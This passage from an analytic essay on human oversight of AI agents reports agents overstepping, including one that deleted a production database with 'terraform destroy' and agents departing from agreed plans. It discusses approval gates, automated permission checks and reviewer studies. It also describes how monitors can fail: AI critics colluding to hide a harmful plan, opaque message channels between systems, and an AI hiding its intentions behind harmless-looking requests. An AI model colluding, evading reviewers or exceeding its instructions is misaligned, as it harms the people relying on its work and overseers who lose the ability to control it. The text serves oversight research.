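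The reply addresses the claim that the parts must be too weak, but accepts that one of them may be as capable as Soares fears. The design's safety then depends on whether the other parts would expose a harmful plan. If the proposer hides a harmful step, a critic might recognise it and not report it. Drexler quotes Paul Christiano as saying that worries about such collusion are fairly common among the few people most interested in AI control, and have led them to dismiss otherwise promising approaches.

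Drexler considers collusion fragile. Large human conspiracies are hard to maintain because any member can defect. He argues that developers can deliberately make AI systems different from one another, which "can almost guarantee" that they fail to cooperate. He thinks anyone who rejects the approach because of collusion should offer something close to a theorem. That seems too demanding, since he hasn't proved his own claim either. He would also allow the systems that develop proposals to exchange messages that people can't read, as long as the final plan is clear. This may produce better plans, but it gives the systems a channel they could use to collude.

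Parts of the system can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three critics each have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the payroll server. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as reading logs that begin the day after payday, the figure is 20 per cent. Using models from three different developers would not fix the gap in the logs, but asking the payroll department might help.

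### Letting an AI shorten the list

Rival proposers give the engineer more to choose from. Researchers have also tested AI systems that remove options and let a person pick from those that remain. Most of this work uses *prediction sets*, which are lists of the answers a model rates as plausible.

A method called conformal prediction determines how long each list should be. Suppose a developer has 99 past cases with known answers. For each case, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high number means the model did badly. The developer sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cutoff. If it is 0.7, the list for a new case includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 30 per cent. On average, such lists contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the new cases resemble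 the old ones. When the model is confident, the list may have only one answer.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether lists of varying length help people. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what sort of thing a name refers to. They also randomly assigned each person to receive no help, a list of the model's top three answers, or a conformal list, whose length varies. They adjusted the conformal lists to contain the right answer about as often as the top-three lists did. Everyone could see all the possible answers and was free to ignore the list.

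People were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the fixed ones in all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1 per cent of the time with conformal lists and 55.4 per cent with fixed lists of three answers. Conformal lists were shorter on average and gave people an idea of how sure the model was. They did not consistently make people faster.

On the emotion task, though, the model's own top answer was right 67.2 per cent of the time, which was better than people did with its help. The model alone also did better than people with its help on the task with names. With photographs, people in every group did better than the model, but its lists tended to make them less accurate on the kinds of object it recognised badly, such as bandages and buckets.

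If people often reject good suggestions, a designer might stop them from choosing anything else. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices when sorting blurry pictures into 16 categories. The strict version made people choose from the suggested categories, while the lenient version added an "Other" button that let them pick any category. People on their own were right 76 per cent of the time, and the model was right 84.8 per cent of the time.

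The strict version gave higher accuracy across the range of settings that worked well. In the lenient version, people sometimes found the right category when it was missing from the list, but they more often got the answer wrong when it was on the list.

### A wildfire on a ten-by-ten grid

Each picture calls for one answer, whereas a company's decisions about its servers affect its later choices. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studied linked decisions using a game in which players try to contain a forest fire. At each step, the fire spreads at random to neighbouring squares, and the player puts out one burning square. An AI trained on the game scored every burning square, and the software faded out the low-scoring ones so that players could not select them.

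The 1,600 participants played ten games each. At the best setting, players did about 30 per cent better on average than people who could choose any burning square. They also did 2.3 per cent better than the AI, which was itself far better than unaided people. So the restrictions prevented many of the players' mistakes, while still letting them correct some of the AI's.

The gain over the AI is small, and the researchers picked the best of 45 settings after seeing the results, which tends to overstate how well that setting works. The gain was still statistically significant when they combined the games from a group of settings around the best one, but they had chosen that group from the same data. The task was also a toy game. Even so, the result shows that a person can add something to a stronger AI without knowing when to trust it, because the software sets how much freedom the person has.

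### How long the list should be

The wildfire software controls the number of options with a parameter ε, between 0 and 1. It rescales the AI's scores so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then shows every option whose score is within ε of the best. The table applies this rule to the cloud bill, using invented scores.

| Option | Rescaled score | Appears if ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
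| Shut down idle servers | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sign a one-year contract | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Move old backups | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Resize the databases | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 1 |

At ε = 0, the engineer sees only the option the AI ranks highest, so the AI in effect decides, while at ε = 1 she sees every option. Because the range includes both extremes, the best setting can't do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, as long as the developer measures the results accurately enough to find it.

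The developer finds the value of ε by trial. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play many games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. It drops any part whose average result is too far below the best, splits the remaining parts in half, and repeats. This works only if similar values of ε give similar results. To ensure that they do, the software adds a small random boost to the score of every option except the top one, so that an option near the cutoff appears only some of the time.

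Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found a way for the program to find a good setting for lists of answers with far fewer trials. If someone picks the right category from a list of six, they would presumably also have picked it from a shorter list that still included it, so one answer provides information about many possible settings.

Either way, the developer needs many decisions whose results are known. One demonstration of the wildfire procedure, which reused data from the study, could use up to 30,000 games. A company that reorganises its servers once a month will never have that many decisions to learn from, and it may wait a year to find out whether a contract was a good idea. It could tune a list of routine suggestions, such as which servers to resize each night, but would have to choose the length of a list of major plans by judgement.

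### When the right option is missing

Someone who has to choose from a list will be wrong if the right answer isn't on it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) measured how often this causes harm, which they define as a case where a person answered correctly alone but would have answered incorrectly with the system. If a shorter list never makes a person worse at finding the right answer when it is listed, these are exactly the cases in which the person was right alone and the list left out their answer.

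In data from two studies of people labelling images, every setting that removed options caused some harm. Average accuracy rose, but the system forced some people into mistakes.

A developer can limit this harm in advance, using cases that people have already decided without help. If there are *n* such cases, and the list would have blocked a correct answer in *k* of them at a given setting, that setting is acceptable when (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the chosen limit. With 120 cases, the list may block up to five correct answers under a 5 per cent limit, but none under a 1 per cent limit. In the experiments, the most accurate settings caused more harm than a 1 per cent limit allows, so meeting that limit would mean accepting lower accuracy.

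The calculation depends on the assumption about shorter lists, which no experiment can fully check because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. A weaker assumption that researchers can test gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one. The method also counts all mistakes equally, so a list that hides the best way to resize a database would count the same as one that hides the need to keep the payroll server.

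The limits are also averages. A list could contain the right answer for nearly every ordinary server and still usually omit it for rare servers with unusual jobs. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee for a whole set of cases may not hold for particular groups within it, such as the cases that produce long lists.

The strict designs also remove the option to refuse, which matters for a proposal-only system. Every picture in the experiments had a correct label, and the fire always gave players a reason to put out a square. Changing nothing is often the right decision about a company's servers, but in the table above that option appears only when the engineer can see everything. If the company copied the strict design, the AI would have decided that something must change. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, this removes the fallback that limits the agenda setter. The AI could offer storage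 cuts of 60 and 70 per cent, and the engineer would have to accept a cut of at least 60 per cent.

A company can avoid this by putting "do nothing" on every list, whatever its score. An "Other" button would protect the engineer from more kinds of omission, but the experiment with pictures suggests that people will also use it to reject good lists. The strict list is probably better for routine choices with a measurable right answer, but the button seems worth some loss of average accuracy when a plan could lose the company's data.

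### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A short list shows the engineer which options the AI kept but gives her little help in choosing between them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. Someone might pick the answer they already favoured if it is on the list, or start again and compare only the answers listed. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reviews research suggesting that long lists may also confuse people or slow them down.

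In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that AI systems present the evidence for and against each option, without necessarily recommending one. He calls this *evaluative AI*. Most decision aids instead recommend an answer and then give reasons for it.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool for analysing images and demonstrates it by showing users the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. The tool uses weight of evidence, which compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. This is usually calculated as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so evidence for the hypothesis gets a positive number and evidence against it gets a negative one.

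Server 17 has a wiki note saying "no longer used" and a spike in activity at the end of every month. The spike is 50 times as likely if someone needs the server as if nobody does, so its weight in favour of the server being needed is ln(50), or about +3.9. The note is a quarter as likely if someone needs the server, so its weight is ln(0.25), or about −1.4. An AI that recommended keeping the server might show only the total. This system shows both weights, so the engineer can see that the records conflict, and she may know that the person who wrote the note never worked on payroll.

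The engineer can also propose options herself. She could ask for the evidence on keeping all forty servers and deleting old test data instead, even if the AI had not suggested it. This makes her a rival proposer, like the one that limited the agenda setter in the storage example. The AI still controls which evidence she sees, and its measurements may omit something important, but it no longer decides alone which options she considers.

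Exploring options takes more work than accepting a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that decision makers may prefer the easier approach, and suggests evaluative AI for experts who have time to explore the options and are accountable for the result. Miller himself acknowledges that recommendations may work best when people have to make many decisions. An engineer deciding whether to sign a one-year contract could reasonably spend an afternoon on the evidence, but not on each of thirty small changes a day.

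## Approving single actions, whole plans or finished work

A company can require a person's approval before each action, before a plan starts, or after the work is finished but before it takes effect. The timing matters because an engineer with thirty small changes to review each day can't study every one. Coding agents already use all three arrangements, and most of the evidence on how people approve an AI's work comes from programmers.

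Suppose the cloud-bill AI now has the passwords and is about to shut down the forty idle servers, one of which runs the payroll. The company keeps a text file that lists its servers, and a program called Terraform creates or deletes real servers to match the file. The AI can send commands to the servers one at a time, or edit the file and leave the edit for the engineer to approve.

| | Before each action | Before the plan starts | Before finished work takes effect |
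|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer sees | A command with a server's serial number | A page on which kinds of server will go, and why | Forty deleted entries, and Terraform's list of what it will destroy |
| How often she is asked | Forty times or more | Once, and again after each revision | Once, and again after each revision |
| What may be past undoing | Data lost through commands she approved earlier | Usually nothing | Anything the AI deleted or sent while preparing the edit |
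| What can slip past | The combined effect of many small steps | Departures from the plan | Side effects outside the file, and one bad line among many |

### One command at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This seems like the tightest control, because the engineer can refuse such an action before it happens.

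A person approving a single action usually has very little to judge it by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives reviewers much less information than a plan or a preview of an edited file. A prompt that reads "stop server i-0f3a", for example, doesn't show whether the server runs the payroll. A script can hide even more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

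An attempt to save money on cloud hosting went wrong in February 2026 partly because a command didn't show what it would do. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes how he put a new website on the same infrastructure as his online courses, against Claude Code's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had changed computers and left behind Terraform's record of what already existed, so Terraform started creating everything again. He told Claude Code to delete the duplicates and meanwhile copied over the old record. Claude Code replaced the current record with the old one, then said it would finish with "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the record.

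Grigorev thought this looked logical and let it run. It deleted the courses' database, with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy he couldn't see. The command was the same two words whichever record Terraform used, so reading it carefully would not have revealed the danger. A list of what the command was about to delete would have included the database. Grigorev now has the agent write a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself, so the agent only proposes actions.

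Approving single actions is an even weaker check when people have to do it repeatedly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without a close look. The figure was still 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70 per cent against 43), and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much each group used agents.

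### A plan before anything changes

When the engineer approves a whole plan before work starts, she reads about the entire job at once. She can object to shutting down servers in the last week of the month, an issue that would never come up in forty separate prompts. If she rejects the plan, the company has lost a few minutes. Claude Code may run commands to explore while planning, but it normally can't edit the project until someone approves the plan.

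A plan describes work the AI has yet to do, so it may say "shut down servers with no logins for thirty days" without naming any. The AI could follow that plan exactly and still shut down the payroll server. It could also depart from the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of failures, and 11.5 per cent of them involve an agent leaving the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user. Because this is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents depart from plans.

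One approval may also cover everything that follows. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and review each edit by hand, or approve it and let software check the remaining actions. An engineer who chooses the software never sees the list of forty servers unless the plan included it. The company could add another approval step after the AI chooses the servers and before it stops them, so that the engineer at least sees their names. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming partway through a task to confirming at the end, though their preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

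### Finished work that has not taken effect

The AI can also do the whole job on a draft. It removes forty entries from the server file and sends the engineer a pull request. The payroll keeps running until she merges the edit into the official version. She can see exactly which servers will be removed, and she can usually tell from the edit if the AI has departed from its plan.

However, the draft shows only what is in the file. While preparing it, the AI may have run commands that deleted data or exposed passwords. Wu and colleagues point out that such effects may never appear in the code. Some actions can't be held as a draft for approval, such as switching off a server to see whether anyone needs it.

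Finished work can also be long. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. More than half found large changes hard to review, and about half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. OpenAI found that an AI reviewer caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole codebase and run code. An engineer who reads only a list of forty similar deleted entries lacks that context, and can't see from the list that a payroll program elsewhere depends on one of them.

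Salerno and colleagues also cite research in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than those written by people alone. The AI's changes may have been simpler, so this doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

An approval gate may record an approval that no person gave. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that had begun requiring someone other than a change's author to approve it. In 71 of the next 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. The software could check that the right account had approved a change, but not who was using the account.

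### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of prompts for single actions but reject 39 per cent of plans. The company takes the high approval rate for single actions as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

Reviewers who approve almost every action may well not be reading them, but this can't be inferred from the approval rate alone. If 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of the proposals, while someone who never reads anything would approve 100 per cent. A reviewer who approves 97 per cent has refused 30 actions, which could include all ten bad ones or none of them.

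A reviewer can approve nearly everything without being careless, as OpenAI's AI reviewer for its Codex agent shows. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The reviewer examines the other 720 and approves 713, or 99 per cent. In tests on invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, the same reviewer stopped about 90 per cent.

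The 39 per cent is also hard to interpret. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can choose "No, keep planning", whether to fix a serious fault or to get a different style of code. An engineer who asks for two rounds of changes and then approves has rejected two plans out of three, even though she and the AI ended up agreeing. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* spent a long time on a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already existed. Unnecessary parts are a good reason to reject a plan, but rejecting it for that reason does not avert a danger.

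People also request plans for some kinds of work and not others. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the guide to a competing agent, recommends planning for ambiguous or high-impact jobs and skipping it for obvious fixes. We would expect users to disagree more about ambiguous jobs even if they read every prompt with the same care.

The plan figure suggests that people engage with plans and use them to change the AI's direction. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Reviewing a plan gives the engineer a natural opportunity to refuse the approach. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

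### How the automated check works

To address the problem of people approving actions by reflex, Anthropic offers auto mode, now the default for many users, in which software decides whether most actions go ahead. Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits to project files, which programmers can usually reverse. A second AI model reviews most of the rest, including commands that could delete a server.

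Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-step review. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons at more length and may change its answer. When an action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

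The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. This solves the problem with "consolidate storage", because the model would receive only the delete commands and the engineer's original request.

In early tests, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues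 (2026) tested an early version on deliberately vague tasks and found that it let through 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute this result to the different kind of task, not to an error in Anthropic's figure.

### One dangerous prompt in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic then compared the check with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked.

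Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's counts give the overlap:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A system that required both the tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the fall may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so made up more of the later group.

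Anthropic, which chose the setting and the comparison, sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read the commands than an engineer whose mistake could delay colleagues' pay. The test used plainly dangerous commands, which probably helped the machine too, since it can recognise those from the text, but recognising the danger in "Stop server i-0f3a" requires knowing what the server does.

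The gap is still enormous, and these differences are unlikely to account for all of it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the check let 11 per cent of the commands through. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a long run of prompts that people click through. It is much weaker evidence about an engineer who reads one important command slowly, and it didn't test approval of plans or finished work.

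People did far better in a smaller study by an independent researcher. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

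Several differences might explain the contrast with 13.6 per cent. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved, and were too few to cause much fatigue. More than a third of the actions were also out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They were selective about what they blocked, with 30 of the 34 letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 11 letting it buy a $25 lounge pass.

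Yan also tested whether a machine could save people's attention for the actions that mattered. In another group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved 46 per cent of those seven and were no stricter than the people who saw all 18 actions. A third group wrote rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140, so most of the decisions came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Cutting the number of prompts may be necessary for careful review, but it wasn't enough in this study.

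### Harm in flagged sessions

A test environment can't show how often real work goes wrong, so Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

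Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages don't show how many sessions were flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so the automatic sessions would have had more of it. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, the manual sessions would have had more than twice as much serious harm.

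People also choose the mode to suit the job. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when a session involves Terraform or Amazon's cloud. If many engineers do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can destroy a database. On the other hand, agents in auto mode work nine times longer between interruptions, which gives them more opportunities to do harm, so the lower figure might understate how well the check works. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer, but it can't separate the effect of the check from differences in the work people do in each mode.

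### What the person could have added

Replacing a distracted person with the check seems to lose very little when a command is plainly dangerous. The payroll server is a different problem because, according to Anthropic's settings guide, the reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not what the commands return. If the agent pulls up the usage logs, the model deciding whether to allow the shutdown won't see the payroll server's month-end spike in them.

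The check might still block the shutdown, because a general request like "cut the bill" doesn't count as consent to a specific destructive action. The engineer could then reply, "Yes, shut down all forty." Consent that specific can satisfy most of the check's rules, and the payroll stops. The engineer is the right person to ask, but asking her prevents the mistake only if she knows what the shutdown would affect.

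People also stop agents for reasons unrelated to danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A safety check could let an agent spend all night on a harmless but useless reorganisation of the servers. Someone who was approving each step, and still reading them, might have noticed the problem after the second one.

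A machine reviewer can also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate agent as the reviewer because the working agent has an incentive to treat approval as an obstacle to finishing the task. They warn that an AI hiding its intentions could still submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which would include shutting down forty servers. It has said that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. Kunsman checked such work by hand because "you're still responsible for what happens."

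A company can let the check handle routine actions and require a person's approval for the rest. By default, the check now blocks "terraform destroy", the command that deleted Grigorev's database, and users can add rules that make chosen commands always prompt for approval. But a simple rule matches only the start of a command. Anthropic warns in its guide that a rule for "git push", which sends code to a shared server, misses the command when an option comes between the two words.

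## How well people judge what an AI proposes

A rule that sends a risky command to the engineer helps only if she can tell whether to approve it. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, but they were working through a long series of prompts on a project that wasn't theirs. Other researchers have given people time to examine a single plan or finished piece of work, and these reviewers also missed many faults, often while feeling sure they had checked properly.

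Researchers call it *overreliance* when someone accepts an AI's wrong output even though they could have found the error. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. If they do this often enough, they can do worse than the AI alone, whose results they would have matched exactly by accepting everything.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

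The experiments ranged from sorting images to predicting house prices, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common measure called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores typically vary. If engineers' scores on a test of reviewing cloud plans typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

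| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
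| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first row means that the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. This is the relevant comparison when the law or a company's rules require an engineer to decide. If the company could instead let the AI act alone, the relevant comparison is between the reviewing engineer's decisions and the AI's, and those results are much less encouraging.

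How well people judge an AI's proposals depends heavily on whether they or the AI were better at the task to begin with. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. That is less than the AI's own score, so they must have overruled it on some reviews that it had judged correctly. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, better than either alone. They must have used the AI's answer for some birds that they would have got wrong, and ignored many of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

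The difference between decisions and creative work is statistically reliable, but the gain for creative work is not, because it is based on only 34 of the 370 results. Vaccaro and colleagues think people and AI divide creative work more naturally. A person might supply the idea for a document while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but not statistically significant.

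All of this work predates today's models by several generations, and about nine in ten of the results concern a choice between fixed options, so the averages are weak evidence about an engineer reviewing a long plan from a current system. The difference between cases where the person was stronger and cases where the AI was stronger may well hold for longer than the averages, because it depends on people's judgement as well as the AI's. If it does, reviewers will reduce accuracy on more and more tasks as models overtake them, unless something helps them recognise the AI's mistakes.

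### Learning when to trust it

The design of the experiments may partly explain why people recognised so few mistakes. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. They found that a typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on results.

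Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

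People plausibly learn to distrust a bad reason only after seeing it fail. If an AI proposes shutting down a server because it has had no logins for thirty days, the reason will sound good to an engineer each time she reads it, until she sees it fail, for example on a server that runs scheduled jobs and never needs a login.

Engineers who review an AI's proposals at a cloud company have poor conditions for learning to judge them. If an engineer approves shutting down a server that payroll needs, she may not find out until payday, and she learns whether a one-year contract was a good choice only after a year. She also gets feedback only on the proposals she approves, because if she refuses a shutdown, she may never learn whether anyone needed the server. The company could have her practise on old plans whose results it already knows.

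Adding explanations to an AI's advice does little to improve people's choices. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people choosing between fixed answers. Some explanations listed the facts that had counted most, some described what would have changed the AI's answer, and others offered similar cases. People who received advice with explanations did better than people with no help (*g* = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone (*g* = 0.09). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given explanations would outscore about 54 per cent of those given only the advice, where 50 would mean no difference.

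Even this small benefit may be overstated. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the least risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the most. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. An explanation of why the AI recommends a shutdown is therefore a weak safeguard, at least if the engineer has nothing else to check it against.

### Plans that look reasonable

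A person can change one step of an agent's plan instead of accepting or rejecting the whole plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happened when people took part in the planning, the execution, or both. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step.

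People could repair a flawed plan and correct mistakes as the assistant carried it out, which led to better results, but on some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. It did not make their trust match whether the assistant had succeeded. He et al. think plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong.

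An AI's plan to cut a cloud bill might be to list the servers with no recent logins, check that their activity is low, then shut them down. A careful engineer might well work in the same order. But she couldn't tell from the order of the steps that the activity logs begin the day after payday, so a server used only to run payroll could look idle.

The same thing happened when people reviewed completed work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people judged answers that an AI had found by browsing the web. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often gave the way the AI had worked as their reason. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A sensible procedure is some evidence that the answer is right, but people can't tell from it whether the AI misread a page.

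### Silent faults

The clearest evidence about which checks fail comes from programming, where researchers can plant a fault and record everything a reviewer does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, which the checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

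People readily noticed the faults that the checks exposed, but fixed only 28 of the 71 faults (39 per cent) that the checks missed. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of these people had done some checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the reviewer did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
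| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Reviewers fixed the two remaining faults by inspecting and editing the code by hand. By far the largest loss was between the first two rows, where people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. A reviewer had to think of refunds, enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the total was not zero.

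The 39 per cent is an average over very different faults. People fixed 75 per cent of the faults in the billing task but only 8 per cent in another, so the figure would change with a different set of tasks. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. People who often used AI agents were no better at fixing these faults than people who rarely used agents.

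People were about as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed one, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time on those tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured its reviewers' attention by clicks and keystrokes might therefore reward those who miss faults.

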